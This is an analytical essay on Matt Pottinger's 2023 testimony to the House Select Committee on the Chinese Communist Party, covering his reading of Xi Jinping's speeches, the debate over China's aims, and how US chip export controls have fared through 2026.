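# Matt Pottinger's February 2023 Testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party

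## The hearing and the witness

On the evening of February 28, 2023, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Donald Trump, testified at the first hearing of a new US House committee on competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He argued that Xi Jinping, the party's leader, has set out hostile aims in speeches meant for party members, and that the United States should respond by limiting China's access to American technology, capital and data. He made most of that argument in his written testimony, and his spoken remarks were much shorter.

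### The select committee

The House voted to set up the select committee on January 10, 2023, by 365 votes to 65. All 65 opponents were Democrats, while 146 Democrats voted in favor (House Republican Cloakroom, *Tuesday, January 10th, 2023*, 2023). Sentinel Colorado (2023) reported that most of the opponents feared the committee would contribute to a rise in anti-Asian hate crimes. Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised the same fear in the floor debate but said that, having read the text, he would vote yes (Congressional Record, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States*, 2023). Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, gave McGovern his word that the committee would not be partisan. An earlier House task force on China had consisted only of Republicans because the Democrats declined to join.

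The House first capped the committee at 16 members. Three weeks later, it passed a resolution raising the cap to 24, of whom the Speaker could name up to 11 after consulting the Democratic leader (Congressional Record, *Providing for a Certain Total Number of Members on Certain Select Committees*, 2023). The committee then had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, by The Wire China's count (2023).

It cannot pass bills, even to the floor. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), the founding resolution, members gave it no authority to act on any bill and made investigating and recommending its only job. Any law that it wanted had to go through the ordinary committees. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired it, hoped to keep good ideas from dying in the gaps between those committees, and guessed that there were at least ten bills that his members could endorse together.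 So Pottinger was asking for strict limits on technology and capital from people who could not impose them. (Several of the tools he had in mind belong to the executive branch anyway.)

The House set a deadline of December 31, 2024 for the committee's reports, then re-established the committee for the next Congress, according to the committee's *Rules of the Select Committee*. Two members who attended the first hearing now lead the committee. The encyclopedia article *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States* lists John Moolenaar, a Republican, as chairman since 2024 and Ro Khanna as the senior Democrat since 2026.

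The committee's senior Democrat in February 2023 was Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. He and Gallagher presented a joint video and agreed on much, including that both parties had been wrong to expect trade to liberalise China, but their tone differed. Gallagher called the competition an "existential struggle" and warned that time was not on America's side. Krishnamoorthi said he did not want a war with China, cold or hot, and spent much of his opening statement on investment at home and on avoiding prejudice against Asian Americans.

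The timing helped the committee draw an audience. On January 28, US officials had detected a Chinese balloon entering American airspace near the Aleutian Islands. It crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. Beijing called it a weather balloon that had blown off course, but a US defence official flatly denied this in Garamone's *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast*. The war in Ukraine had just entered its second year, and China, Russia's most important partner, had marked the anniversary with a call for peace talks. Relations were also strained over Taiwan. Chinese forces had fired missiles over the island the previous summer, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, visited it. Not everyone thought a prime-time hearing would help. Michael Swaine, a Washington analyst of Chinese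 security policy, told reporters that the committee was one more sign of a "downward spiral" and would push President Joe Biden towards a harder line.

### Pottinger and the other witnesses

Pottinger reported from China for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then joined the Marines and served three combat deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2010. Afterwards he founded a consultancy on risk in Asia and ran Asia research at a New York investment fund. He then spent four years on the National Security Council staff. He started as senior director for Asia, where by his own account he led the administration's shift on China policy, and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. He resigned immediately after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Jeremy Goldkorn, an editor who covers China, previewed the hearing in his *Editor's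 note for February 27, 2023* (2023) and thought it fair to call Pottinger "unrelentingly hawkish" on the country.

Pottinger was also a friend of Gallagher's. Gallagher told the hearing that they had met as Marines in western Iraq, and that Pottinger had patiently turned him from a student of the Arab world into a China watcher.

House rules require private witnesses to disclose their interests. On his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form, Pottinger said he represented the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University where he was a visiting fellow, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank whose China programme he chaired. He reported no relevant federal grants and no money from foreign governments. He also disclosed that he was a fiduciary (a director, officer or adviser, for instance) of Garnaut Global LLC, an organisation with an interest in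 the hearing's subject.

Garnaut Global researches China from open sources and sells the results to asset managers and companies. Pottinger later became its chief executive, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Matt Pottinger*. Monash University's *John Garnaut* describes the firm's founder as leading researchers who search Chinese-language material to map the party's organisation and explain its ideology. Pottinger's testimony uses more or less the same method. He disclosed his tie to the firm, and it does not make his reading of the party wrong, but it is relevant to his claim that night that big money managers have paid too little attention to where their money goes in China.

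Three other witnesses testified with Pottinger, including Tong Yi and Scott Paul. Tong joined the 1989 student protests in Beijing and later interpreted for the dissident Wei Jingsheng. After she and Wei met an American assistant secretary of state, the Chinese authorities arrested her and sent her to a labour camp. Paul heads the Alliance for American Manufacturing, which manufacturers formed with the United Steelworkers union. He blamed trade with China for the loss of 3.7 million American jobs.

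The third was H.R. McMaster, a retired lieutenant general who had been Pottinger's boss as Trump's national security adviser from February 2017 to April 2018. He had commercial ties of his own, which suggest differing interests. Goldkorn noted that he sat on the board of Zoom, which had operations in China, and on the advisory board of Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence about China.

McMaster's main charge was that the West had financed its own rival. Leaders in business, universities and government had assumed that China would liberalise as it grew richer. Meanwhile, he wrote in *Testimony of Lt. General H.R. McMaster* (2023), the United States and other free countries "underwrote the erosion of their competitive advantages" by transferring capital and technology to China. McMaster put no figure on the transfer, but Paul claimed that big American companies had invested $1.3 trillion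 in China over two decades. A total like that includes many ordinary factories and is a poor measure of how much of the money helped the Chinese army.

For companies McMaster proposed a sort of Hippocratic oath, in three parts:

1. Do not help China towards dominance in defence, in technologies with both civilian and military uses, or in critical industries.
2. Do not support its surveillance state, its human-rights abuses or its oppression of minorities.
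3. Do not sacrifice your own company's long-term health for short-term gains.

Because the oath is voluntary, companies that take it may lose sales to competitors that decline. A board has its own reasons to care about the company's long-term health, but the other two promises may reduce its sales. McMaster seems to have seen this problem, since he asked Congress to create incentives for good behaviour and listed tougher measures: export controls, screening of Chinese investment in America and screening of American investment in China. He wrote that full decoupling from the Chinese economy was impractical.

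All four witnesses wanted some kind of harder line on China. The committee called nobody to defend the policy of engagement that the witnesses rejected. The only people who objected outright were two protesters, whom the police removed.

### What Pottinger showed, said and submitted

Pottinger's testimony reached the committee in three forms that are easy to confuse. He began with a three-minute film of quotations from Xi and from Chinese military textbooks, then spoke for about 200 words. According to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Chinese Communist Party's Threat to America* (2023), he compared the party to a series of stage magicians, said that its trick of seeming normal was wearing thin, and thanked the members, but proposed no policy.

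The proposals were in the third part, an eight-page written statement published as Pottinger's *Congressional Testimony* (2023). Most of it interprets Xi's speeches and party documents. The last two pages or so hold six policy principles, which he did not read aloud:

1. Protect the rights of Chinese Americans, and of Chinese nationals in the United States, against both bigotry at home and intimidation by the CCP.
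2. Keep high-level channels to Beijing open, to prevent miscalculation, without expecting much cooperation.
3. Impose steep costs when Beijing harms the United States or its allies, because firmness stabilises the relationship.
4. Constrain Xi now, through military deterrence and strict limits on access to technology, capital and data, rather than after an attack on Taiwan.
5. Adopt "constrainment": accept that the two economies depend on each other, but tilt the dependence in Washington's favour.
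6. Fight back in information warfare by curbing Beijing's platforms in America and helping Chinese citizens to communicate safely.

The hearing lasted just under three hours, and members' questions, at five minutes per member, took up a little over two of them. Pottinger returned to parts of the list in his answers. He repeated the point about high-level channels almost word for word, and he said that a serious effort could punch holes in China's internet censorship. But the members chose the topics, and they asked about fentanyl, farmland, TikTok, the origins of COVID-19 and many other subjects. Someone who watched the hearing without reading the statement would have had a clear idea of what Pottinger feared but only a partial idea of what he wanted done.

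### The tools of restriction

"Strict limits" on technology and capital can mean several things in American law, and the arguments over Pottinger's proposals depend on distinguishing between them.

Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, technology or expertise abroad. Some controls apply to particular products, so a company that wants to ship a certain kind of chip-making machine to China must first apply to the Commerce Department, which may refuse. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, so a sale that would be routine for one Chinese buyer can be blocked for another.

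Neither kind of rule stops an American from buying the customer's shares. A separate Treasury Department list names Chinese military and surveillance companies whose securities Americans may not buy. Andy Barr, a Republican member, called it the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex List at the hearing. Another department keeps the Entity List for a different purpose, and the two lists do not match. A Chinese company on the Entity List can be cut off from American components without a licence while an American pension fund legally continues to hold its stock. Barr wanted the lists coordinated, and Pottinger agreed forcefully.

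McMaster and Paul both asked the government to screen outbound investment, which is American money going into foreign companies. A Treasury list covers only the companies that officials have named on it. Screening would go further by examining investments in sensitive industries, including a venture capitalist's stake in a start-up that no official has heard of. The United States already screened investment in the other direction through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American firms and some land. Pottinger's written statement called for limits on China's access to capital but didn't specify a mechanism. In answer to a question, he said that companies would obey executive orders if the limits were clear enough.

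The witnesses said little about artificial intelligence. Pottinger mentioned "deep fakes" once in his written statement, as one of Beijing's techniques of information warfare, and once aloud, when he said that a free country has no need to peddle them. McMaster addressed the subject more directly, telling the committee that a Chinese company that had received an investment of several hundred million dollars in 2014 now supplied "all the battlefield artificial intelligence" for the Chinese army. He did not name the company, and "all" is a strong claim to make about a single supplier.

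Pottinger's testimony relates to AI through advanced chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models. In his written statement, he praised the October 7 controls, the 2022 U.S. rules that limit China's access to these chips, the machines that make them, and American expertise. He did not mention the rules aloud. When Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, brought them up, she asked Paul about them.

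## What Pottinger said Beijing wants

Pottinger's account of Beijing's aims depends on trusting what Chinese leaders tell the party over what they tell foreigners. In his written statement, he granted that their rhetoric is often confusing, especially when meant for a foreign audience. But Xi's speeches to fellow officials serve as instructions, and the party sometimes holds them back for months or years before publishing them in Chinese. Pottinger drew on "Xi Jinping in His Own Words" (Pottinger, Johnson and Feith, 2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay from a few months earlier that took the same approach.

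The rule makes sense up to a point. A leader has to tell officials what he wants them to do, while he risks little by giving a soothing speech abroad. But leaders also have reasons to sound fierce in front of their own party, such as keeping it disciplined.

### Dual messaging

Pottinger uses the term "dual messaging" for Beijing's practice of giving foreigners reassuring propaganda while giving party members different, authoritative guidance. In one of his examples, Beijing announced in December 2022 that its top economic priority for the next year would be to boost domestic demand and confidence, and share prices rose. It also sent officials to the annual meeting of business leaders at Davos to say that its "rectification" campaigns, which had ruined many private companies, were mostly over. At the same time, Xi issued a set of "side notes", only in Chinese, which foreign investors could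 easily have missed. The notes called for the party to strengthen its "overall leadership over economic work".

When John Moolenaar asked at the hearing about party control of companies, Pottinger repeated the example. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP transcript, he said one way the party controls nominally private companies is by taking a "golden share", which gives it a veto on the board.

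This is good evidence that Beijing changed its emphasis to suit its audience, but weaker evidence that it lied. A government can want private companies both to grow and to obey. The one sentence Pottinger quoted from the notes is about the economy in general, and he gave no reference for it. Still, an investor would have wanted to know about the notes, since a company is riskier to own if the party can overrule its board.

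Of his other examples, the one about Ukraine fits his definition best. He wrote that Chinese leaders professed neutrality in public while describing Russia's invasion behind closed doors as "a counterattack". His example from the October 2022 party congress is weaker. Pottinger contrasted comforting public talk of "reform and opening" with Xi's "internal" revision of the party charter to emphasise "struggle" against the party's enemies, but the charter is a public document.

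### From the Soviet collapse to a new world order

Pottinger then described Xi using speeches and party texts that varied considerably in who was speaking and how secret they were.

| Text | Who addressed whom | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, December 2012 | Xi, new as party leader, to officials in Guangdong province | A Chinese journalist published leaked excerpts in early 2013 |
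| Speech, January 2013 | Xi to new members of the Central Committee, the party's top few hundred officials | It came out after six years of secrecy |
| Document No. 9, April 2013 | The Central Committee to party officials | Someone leaked it to overseas Chinese-language media that summer |
| Speech on Marx's 200th birthday, May 2018 | Xi to a celebration in Beijing | Xinhua, the state news agency, issued it that month |
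| *Strategic Support for Achieving the Great Chinese Rejuvenation*, 2018 | Two editors, Ren Tianyou and Zhao Zhouxian, to senior military officers | The National Defense University Press in Beijing published it; Ian Easton cited such textbooks in a 2022 book |
| Speech, November 2021 | Xi to a meeting of party leaders | The party journal *Qiushi* printed it nearly two months later |

Xi told the Guangdong officials that the Soviet party had collapsed partly because its ideals and beliefs had been shaky. He said a few people had tried to save it by seizing Mikhail Gorbachev, but failed because they lacked "the tools of dictatorship". Pottinger took this phrase to mean control of the army, the security services, propaganda, government data, ideology and the economy, and said that Xi returned to it repeatedly over the next decade. A month later, Xi told the Central Committee that capitalism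 would inevitably perish and socialism would inevitably triumph. He said this would take a long time and that the road was winding, but gave no timetable.

In Document No. 9, the Central Committee warned officials that Western countries were conspiring to infiltrate and overthrow the party. It listed seven "false ideological trends" for them to stamp out, including constitutional democracy, civil society, independent journalism and the idea that Western values are universal.

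Five years later, the editors of the military textbook sounded much more confident. They told officers that the United States was declining, China was growing stronger, Russia was hardening, and Europe was falling into chaos. In a speech published in April 2021, Xi also described the world as being in "chaos." Pottinger inferred that Xi expects China to gain from Western misfortune.

In the November 2021 speech, Xi praised Mao's decision to fight American and UN forces in Korea in 1950, on the principle that one punch now saves a hundred later. He also praised the "decisive measures" that ended the Tiananmen protests in 1989, which he said saved the party. Pottinger wrote that the party seems never to have published an official English translation of the speech and that Western news outlets almost entirely ignored it.

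Pottinger returned to the textbook to describe Xi's ultimate aim. Its editors wrote that the Westphalian system, the order of equal and sovereign states named after the treaties of 1648, had failed to produce stability, and that a new order already under construction would "surpass and supplant" it. Pottinger also cited Xi's foreign-policy slogan, "a Community of Common Destiny for Mankind", and argued that Xi's 2018 speech on Marx ties it to Marx's vision of a stateless, collectivised world. He thinks the party makes the slogan sound harmless in English by translating "common destiny" as "shared future".

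### Hostility, ambition and risk

Pottinger says that Xi is hostile to the West, that he wants to replace the world order, and that he will take risks to do it. He presents these claims together, but each needs different evidence.

There is strong evidence that the party is hostile to the West, including Document No. 9, the January 2013 speech and a textbook that quotes Xi calling the struggle with Western countries "irreconcilable". Much of this hostility is defensive, though. The party's leaders fear that the West will help Chinese citizens overthrow them, and Pottinger agreed, telling the committee that the party fears the Chinese people most of all.

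The claim about the world order has much less support from Xi himself. Pottinger and his co-authors had written in 2022 that replacing the nation-state system is Xi's "explicit objective", but the most explicit passage in the testimony is by the two textbook editors. The army is unlikely to teach its senior officers something that Xi opposed, but a textbook may also be meant to raise morale, and it is not a plan of action. Pottinger said that the textbooks leave "little doubt" that the new order would be socialist and autocratic. The lines he quoted are vaguer and talk about fusing the world's civilisations and keeping to China's own principles.

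Pottinger cited Xi's own speech on Marx, which called for struggling for communism "our entire lives". *Qiushi*'s English-language journal published an English edition within months, reproduced as Xi (2018) in *Xi on Marx*. Its publication supports Pottinger's complaint that Westerners had not been paying attention, but weakens his claim that the party was hiding its beliefs.

Whether Xi will take risks is the hardest of the three questions to settle from speeches. Raja Krishnamoorthi asked about the passage on the Korean War and whether China might attack American forces first. Pottinger said it was possible, because China would want to knock out American capabilities in the western Pacific early and buy time. He then quoted Xi quoting Mao that "we should be willing to ruin our own country" in order to rebuild it. In the written statement, the same words describe Mao's resolve in 1950 rather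 than giving advice for today. Xi also presented that war as a defence against "invaders camping at the gates". His admiration for Mao's very costly gamble is worrying, but the passage gives little idea of when he would take one himself.

Beijing's conduct is better evidence of what it wants. A month after the hearing, Pomfret and Pottinger (2023) pointed to new military readiness laws, new air-raid shelters in cities facing Taiwan and new mobilisation offices across China. They called it foolish not to take Xi "at his word" about readying for war, though they also wrote that conflict was neither certain nor imminent. *Is China Preparing for War?*, a reply in the newsletter Pekingnology, objected that they had presented old facts and statements as new. This matters because they were arguing that something in Beijing had recently changed. A government that expected someone else to start the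 war would also want shelters and laws like these.

Pottinger based his view of how Beijing would respond to American pressure mostly on an analogy. He compared the party to a shark that keeps eating until its nose hits a metal barrier, and that does not take the barrier personally. This fits badly with his own sources. In Document No. 9, the party's leaders treated journalism and civil society as parts of a Western plot, and people who think like that may see a new barrier as more proof of the plot. In Korea, the case that Xi praised, Chinese leaders attacked a stronger opponent near their border. Pottinger may still be right that firmness works better than reassurance, but the texts he quoted do not establish it.

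Pottinger conceded that Beijing's aims may exceed what it can achieve. But he worried that Xi does not seem to think so and might therefore pursue them anyway.

At the hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked whether Xi had changed the party or had only revealed what it always was. Pottinger answered "more of the latter," saying that the party had kept the same aims for decades, sometimes quietly, and that Xi was pursuing them faster. He added that Xi ranks economic growth a distant second, at best, to political control.

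Pottinger cited Frank Dikötter's *China After Mao* and Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* to support his account of the party's older aims. Doshi, who was then working in the Biden administration, argues that China has sought to displace the American-led order since the end of the Cold War, first in its region and later globally. According to a review by Mastro (2022), he looked for evidence in China's national security institutions and the state's behavior as well as in authoritative texts. If he is right, the aims will probably outlast Xi, and waiting for a friendlier leader would be a poor strategy.

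Torres then listed China's debts, shrinking population and falling productivity, and asked whether it would overtake the United States. Pottinger was "quite skeptical". He said the real issue was how much damage the party could do to its own people and the world before its system reached a "moment of truth". His claim was more modest than those of some members, such as Andy Barr, who told the hearing that the party was arguably ahead of schedule in a hundred-year effort to replace the United States as the world's superpower.

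### The dispute over China's aims

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) most directly challenges this kind of reading. It used computer-assisted text analysis to study 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". It concluded that China is a status quo power that worries mainly about the stability of its regime, and that its aims are limited to its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations.

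Some of the article's sources pass Pottinger's own test. They include *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi*, the journal that printed the Korea speech, where the researchers found leaders repeating the peaceful message. Beijing also teaches it in primary schools. If the party reserved its reassurances for foreigners, they would be rare in what it tells its own people, but they are not. *What Does China Want?*, a post about the article in the newsletter Pekingnology, asks why analysts should treat hawkish statements as true and dovish ones as lies.

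Pottinger could reply that a newspaper for the masses differs from a closed-door speech to the Central Committee. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objected more broadly that the data show only what China says it wants, and that what it wants its people to believe may differ from what it believes. This is a fair criticism of Kang and his co-authors, but it also applies to Pottinger, because Xi is trying to make officials believe something when he speaks to them.

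Other critics doubted that the method could have found hostile aims at all. In *Correspondence*, a collection of letters by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name will miss. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, argued in Asia Times that Chinese officials never announce plans to bully other governments or carry out cyberattacks, though China does both, so their silence about hegemony proves little. He put more weight on China's conduct, such as building military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea.

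In Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, asked what evidence would persuade people who think China seeks dominance that they are wrong. That question is hard to answer using Pottinger's method. If friendly statements count as deception and hostile ones as sincere, then Xi's actions could count against the theory, but nothing he says could.

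Kuo (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, a podcast interview with Kang and his co-authors, summarised one intermediate position, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss's view that Beijing mainly wants a world in which its own autocracy can survive. Document No. 9 fits that view at least as well as it fits Pottinger's.

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found that a November 2020 State Department study of China's long-term intentions relied in part on a problematic translation of key phrases from a speech by Xi, and took those phrases out of context. That does not show that Pottinger made the same mistake. But he printed the Chinese for only one of the passages he quoted from speeches and textbooks, the textbook line about American decline, so committee members could not check the other translations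 from his statement.

The two sides are closer on Taiwan than they seem. Kang and his co-authors count Taiwan among the places China cares about most, and when they say that China does not threaten its neighbours' existence, they exclude territory it already claims. Roy thought this far from reassuring. Even if China's aims are limited, it could start the war that Pottinger most wanted to deter. But limited aims would weaken the case for restrictions that go beyond preventing that war.

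### Cooperation on global problems

Pottinger also told the committee that Beijing has no interest in working with others on pandemics, drugs, pollution or climate change. He wrote that the CCP is often a leading cause of such problems. He drew partly on his own experience in government. In 2018 he tried to start a dialogue on preventing pandemics, but Beijing would not even share flu samples with the World Health Organization, as WHO members are supposed to do. He came to think that Beijing saw America's wish to cooperate as a chance to extract unrelated concessions.

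His answer to Moolenaar about fentanyl suggests that the rule has exceptions, though the cooperation he described did not solve the problem. He said the Trump administration had made progress in reducing direct shipments from China and had got Beijing to classify the drug as a controlled substance. Chinese companies then sent the ingredients to Mexican cartels instead.

AI is a newer test of Pottinger's rule. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Pottinger might call that a show for foreigners, but in November *Qiushi* published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that runaway progress in AI could threaten human survival. By his rule, he should take the essay seriously as a sign that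 the party sees a real danger, whether or not it would keep an agreement to reduce that danger.

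## Keeping China dependent on foreign chips

Pottinger wanted China to keep buying foreign chips and fail to replace them. The idea is part of "constrainment", the fifth of his six principles, which he contrasted with containment, the American strategy of blocking Soviet expansion during the Cold War. The United States traded little with the Soviet Union, so it could isolate the Soviet economy at little cost to itself, but isolating China's would be expensive. In his written statement, Pottinger said constrainment should undermine Beijing's confidence that it could get what it wants through war, and its hopes of gaining enough economic leverage to coerce democracies. The October 7 controls were the only existing policy he credited with serving those aims.

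### The controls and the oil comparison

Under the October 7 controls, exporters needed a licence to send China the fastest AI chips, or to send chip-making machines to Chinese factories that made advanced memory or made processors at roughly 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing generations). American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help those factories, even if the work involved only foreign machines. Factories making older kinds of chips could still buy most American equipment.

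Pottinger called the limits on equipment and skilled American labour the most important parts of the rules. He didn't explain why, but the ranking follows from his aim of keeping China dependent on foreign chips. A company that buys chips will need more in a few years, but it may be able to stop buying them if it can get chip-making machines. The machines also need constant servicing by skilled workers, so even the equipment already in China is less useful without those workers.

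He explained the aim by comparing chips to oil. China was importing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, much as a country without oil wells imports fuel. Washington should not cut off the fuel, he wrote, and should work to sustain the dependence. What it should prevent is China becoming OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that together produce enough to move the world price. An importer has to worry about its suppliers, while a dominant producer can make its customers worry. (Some readers may also have thought of 1941, when Washington cut off Japan's oil and Japan attacked within months.)

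The oil comparison has two flaws. Unlike oil reserves, chipmaking can be learned, and the fear of losing its supply gives a country good reason to learn it. The October 7 controls also cut off part of the chip supply, since they covered the best AI chips as well as chipmaking equipment. So the comparison fits the equipment limits much better than the rules as a whole.

At the hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Pottinger to name some of Xi's vulnerabilities. Pottinger named Xi's fear of his own people and the loss of access to American capital markets and technology. According to the committee's 2023 transcript, he said that China had not yet reached the self-sufficiency that Xi wanted to use as leverage against other countries. He called American measures so far "baby steps" in the right direction and said he wanted to make the party "sweat for a change". In writing, he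 had called the October 7 controls "useful steps", so he seems to have thought them good but small.

### Has China become the largest chipmaker?

Pottinger wrote that if the government enforces the controls diligently, they "will foil" Xi's ambition to make China the world's largest chipmaker.

China kept importing chips, worth about $416 billion in 2022, $349 billion in 2023 and $386 billion in 2024 according to its customs figures. The dip in 2023 is weak evidence about the controls, because electronics sales slumped worldwide that year. The totals overstate what China itself uses, since its factories put many of these chips into phones and computers for export. Still, China spends enough on foreign chips to be dependent in the sense Pottinger had in mind.

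China can be the largest producer of chips and still depend on foreign ones. SEMI, a trade association for chipmakers' suppliers, forecast in June 2024 that chipmakers in China would be able to process 10.1 million wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month in 2025. That was almost a third of the world total, and Taiwan came second with 5.8 million. By this measure, China is already the largest chipmaker and the prediction was wrong.

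Better enforcement would probably not have kept China dependent on foreign chips, because much of its capacity is for older chips, and the October 7 controls left most of that production unrestricted. At the hearing, Ro Khanna pointed out that the chips in most American cars, refrigerators and dishwashers are older types, at 28 nanometres and above, and that companies were building those in China. He asked Scott Paul whether the United States should subsidise that kind of production too, and Paul said it should. Nobody asked Pottinger the same question, and his statement had not distinguished older chips from advanced ones.

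Pottinger has a much better case for advanced chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because they counted chips Huawei had assembled from a stockpile of Taiwanese-made parts. Production has probably grown since, but Huawei's chips also lag in quality. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, a statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Pottinger (2026) quoted former official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027.

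In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors as of August 2026, but only level with China in AI models. The lead in chips has therefore not produced an equal lead in models.

The "if enforced" condition has not held, at least for chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The Commerce Department had also announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a set of worldwide chip rules from the last days of the Biden administration. That decision opened a way for Chinese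 companies to get advanced chips through their operations abroad. The department moved to close this gap a year later, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone out in the meantime.

The equipment controls, which Pottinger cared about most, also had gaps. He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and could service equipment in Chinese factories in ways that American companies could not. The White House had called in July 2025 for stronger equipment controls and for pressure on allies to match them. By June 2026 neither had happened, according to *AI and the American Dream*, testimony by Feith, one of Pottinger's co-authors on the 2022 essay about Xi.

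All this gives Pottinger a fairly good excuse for any progress China makes in advanced chips. But it also makes his prediction hard to test. Some smuggling is likely under any export control, and his prediction assumes diligent enforcement by several governments at once, which may never happen.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Many critics think the controls defeat their own purpose. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* grants that they bought time but argues that they "promoted domestic self-reliance" and created a parallel Chinese industry beyond Western influence. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* presents other critics' argument that broad restrictions can weaken American companies without measurably improving security.

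The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei. When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, Huawei gains those customers, along with the money and experience it needs to improve. The controls also hurt Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge in the spring of 2025 after Washington blocked sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

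The best reply is that Beijing had decided to build its own chip industry long before the controls. Pottinger cited an estimate that it has put $145 billion into the industry since 2014, eight years before the October 7 controls, and wrote that it set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. Jon Finer, principal deputy national security adviser under Biden, testified beside him. Finer (2026), in a statement also titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, said he knew of no evidence that China would slow its drive to make its own chips even if it could buy better American ones. He added that Chinese officials had gradually moved the technology restrictions to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan, which suggests that the controls are not helping China.

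This reply applies better to Beijing than to Chinese companies, many of which would gladly have kept buying from Nvidia. But the companies may not get to choose. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. If so, lifting the controls might not win the customers back.

Losing sales in China also costs Nvidia less than it would in an ordinary market. Chip factories and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia can therefore probably sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. American makers of chip equipment have a stronger complaint, because if a Dutch or Japanese competitor can fill the order, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the machine.

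Rhodium Group also estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through big American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces tight controls and stops selling advanced chips to China. The estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly China's own chip production grows.

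| US policy | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns. If the critics are entirely right, however, controls cause fast growth in China and deals prevent it. The fair comparison is then between fast growth with controls and slow growth with deals, and the lead is five times in both cases. Even then, the lead in 2027 would have been larger with controls, at twelve times compared with seven times with deals. These are modelled scenarios and could easily be wrong, but they suggest that controls would have to backfire strongly before they stopped increasing the US lead in computing power.

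It is more damaging to the goal Pottinger set in 2023. If China had a fifth of America's computing power, it would resemble OPEC much more with a large chip industry of its own than if it rented that computing power from American companies.

### The argument over the H200

Pottinger submitted his Foreign Affairs Committee statement on January 14, 2026, a day after the Commerce Department formalised President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still very capable. Pottinger called the decision "disastrous". He wrote that the chips would help the Chinese military in areas including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and autonomous drones, and would help subsidised Chinese companies take business from American AI developers and cloud providers.

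Supporters of the sales made an argument that resembles Pottinger's own from 2023. They said that if China could buy enough good American chips, it would become "addicted" to them and give up trying to make its own. Pottinger listed this among the myths that had misled policymakers. He mainly cited Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had told Chinese state media six days earlier that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Pottinger concluded that Beijing would use Nvidia's chips only until Chinese companies could replace them.

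He also quoted scientists at three Chinese AI developers on how far behind China was. One of them, Lin Junyang of Alibaba, gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Pottinger had warned in 2023 against trusting Beijing's public statements, and here he relied on public remarks. The scientists were speaking to a Chinese audience, which makes their remarks more credible, but a scientist who wants a bigger computing budget has a reason to stress the shortage of computing power.

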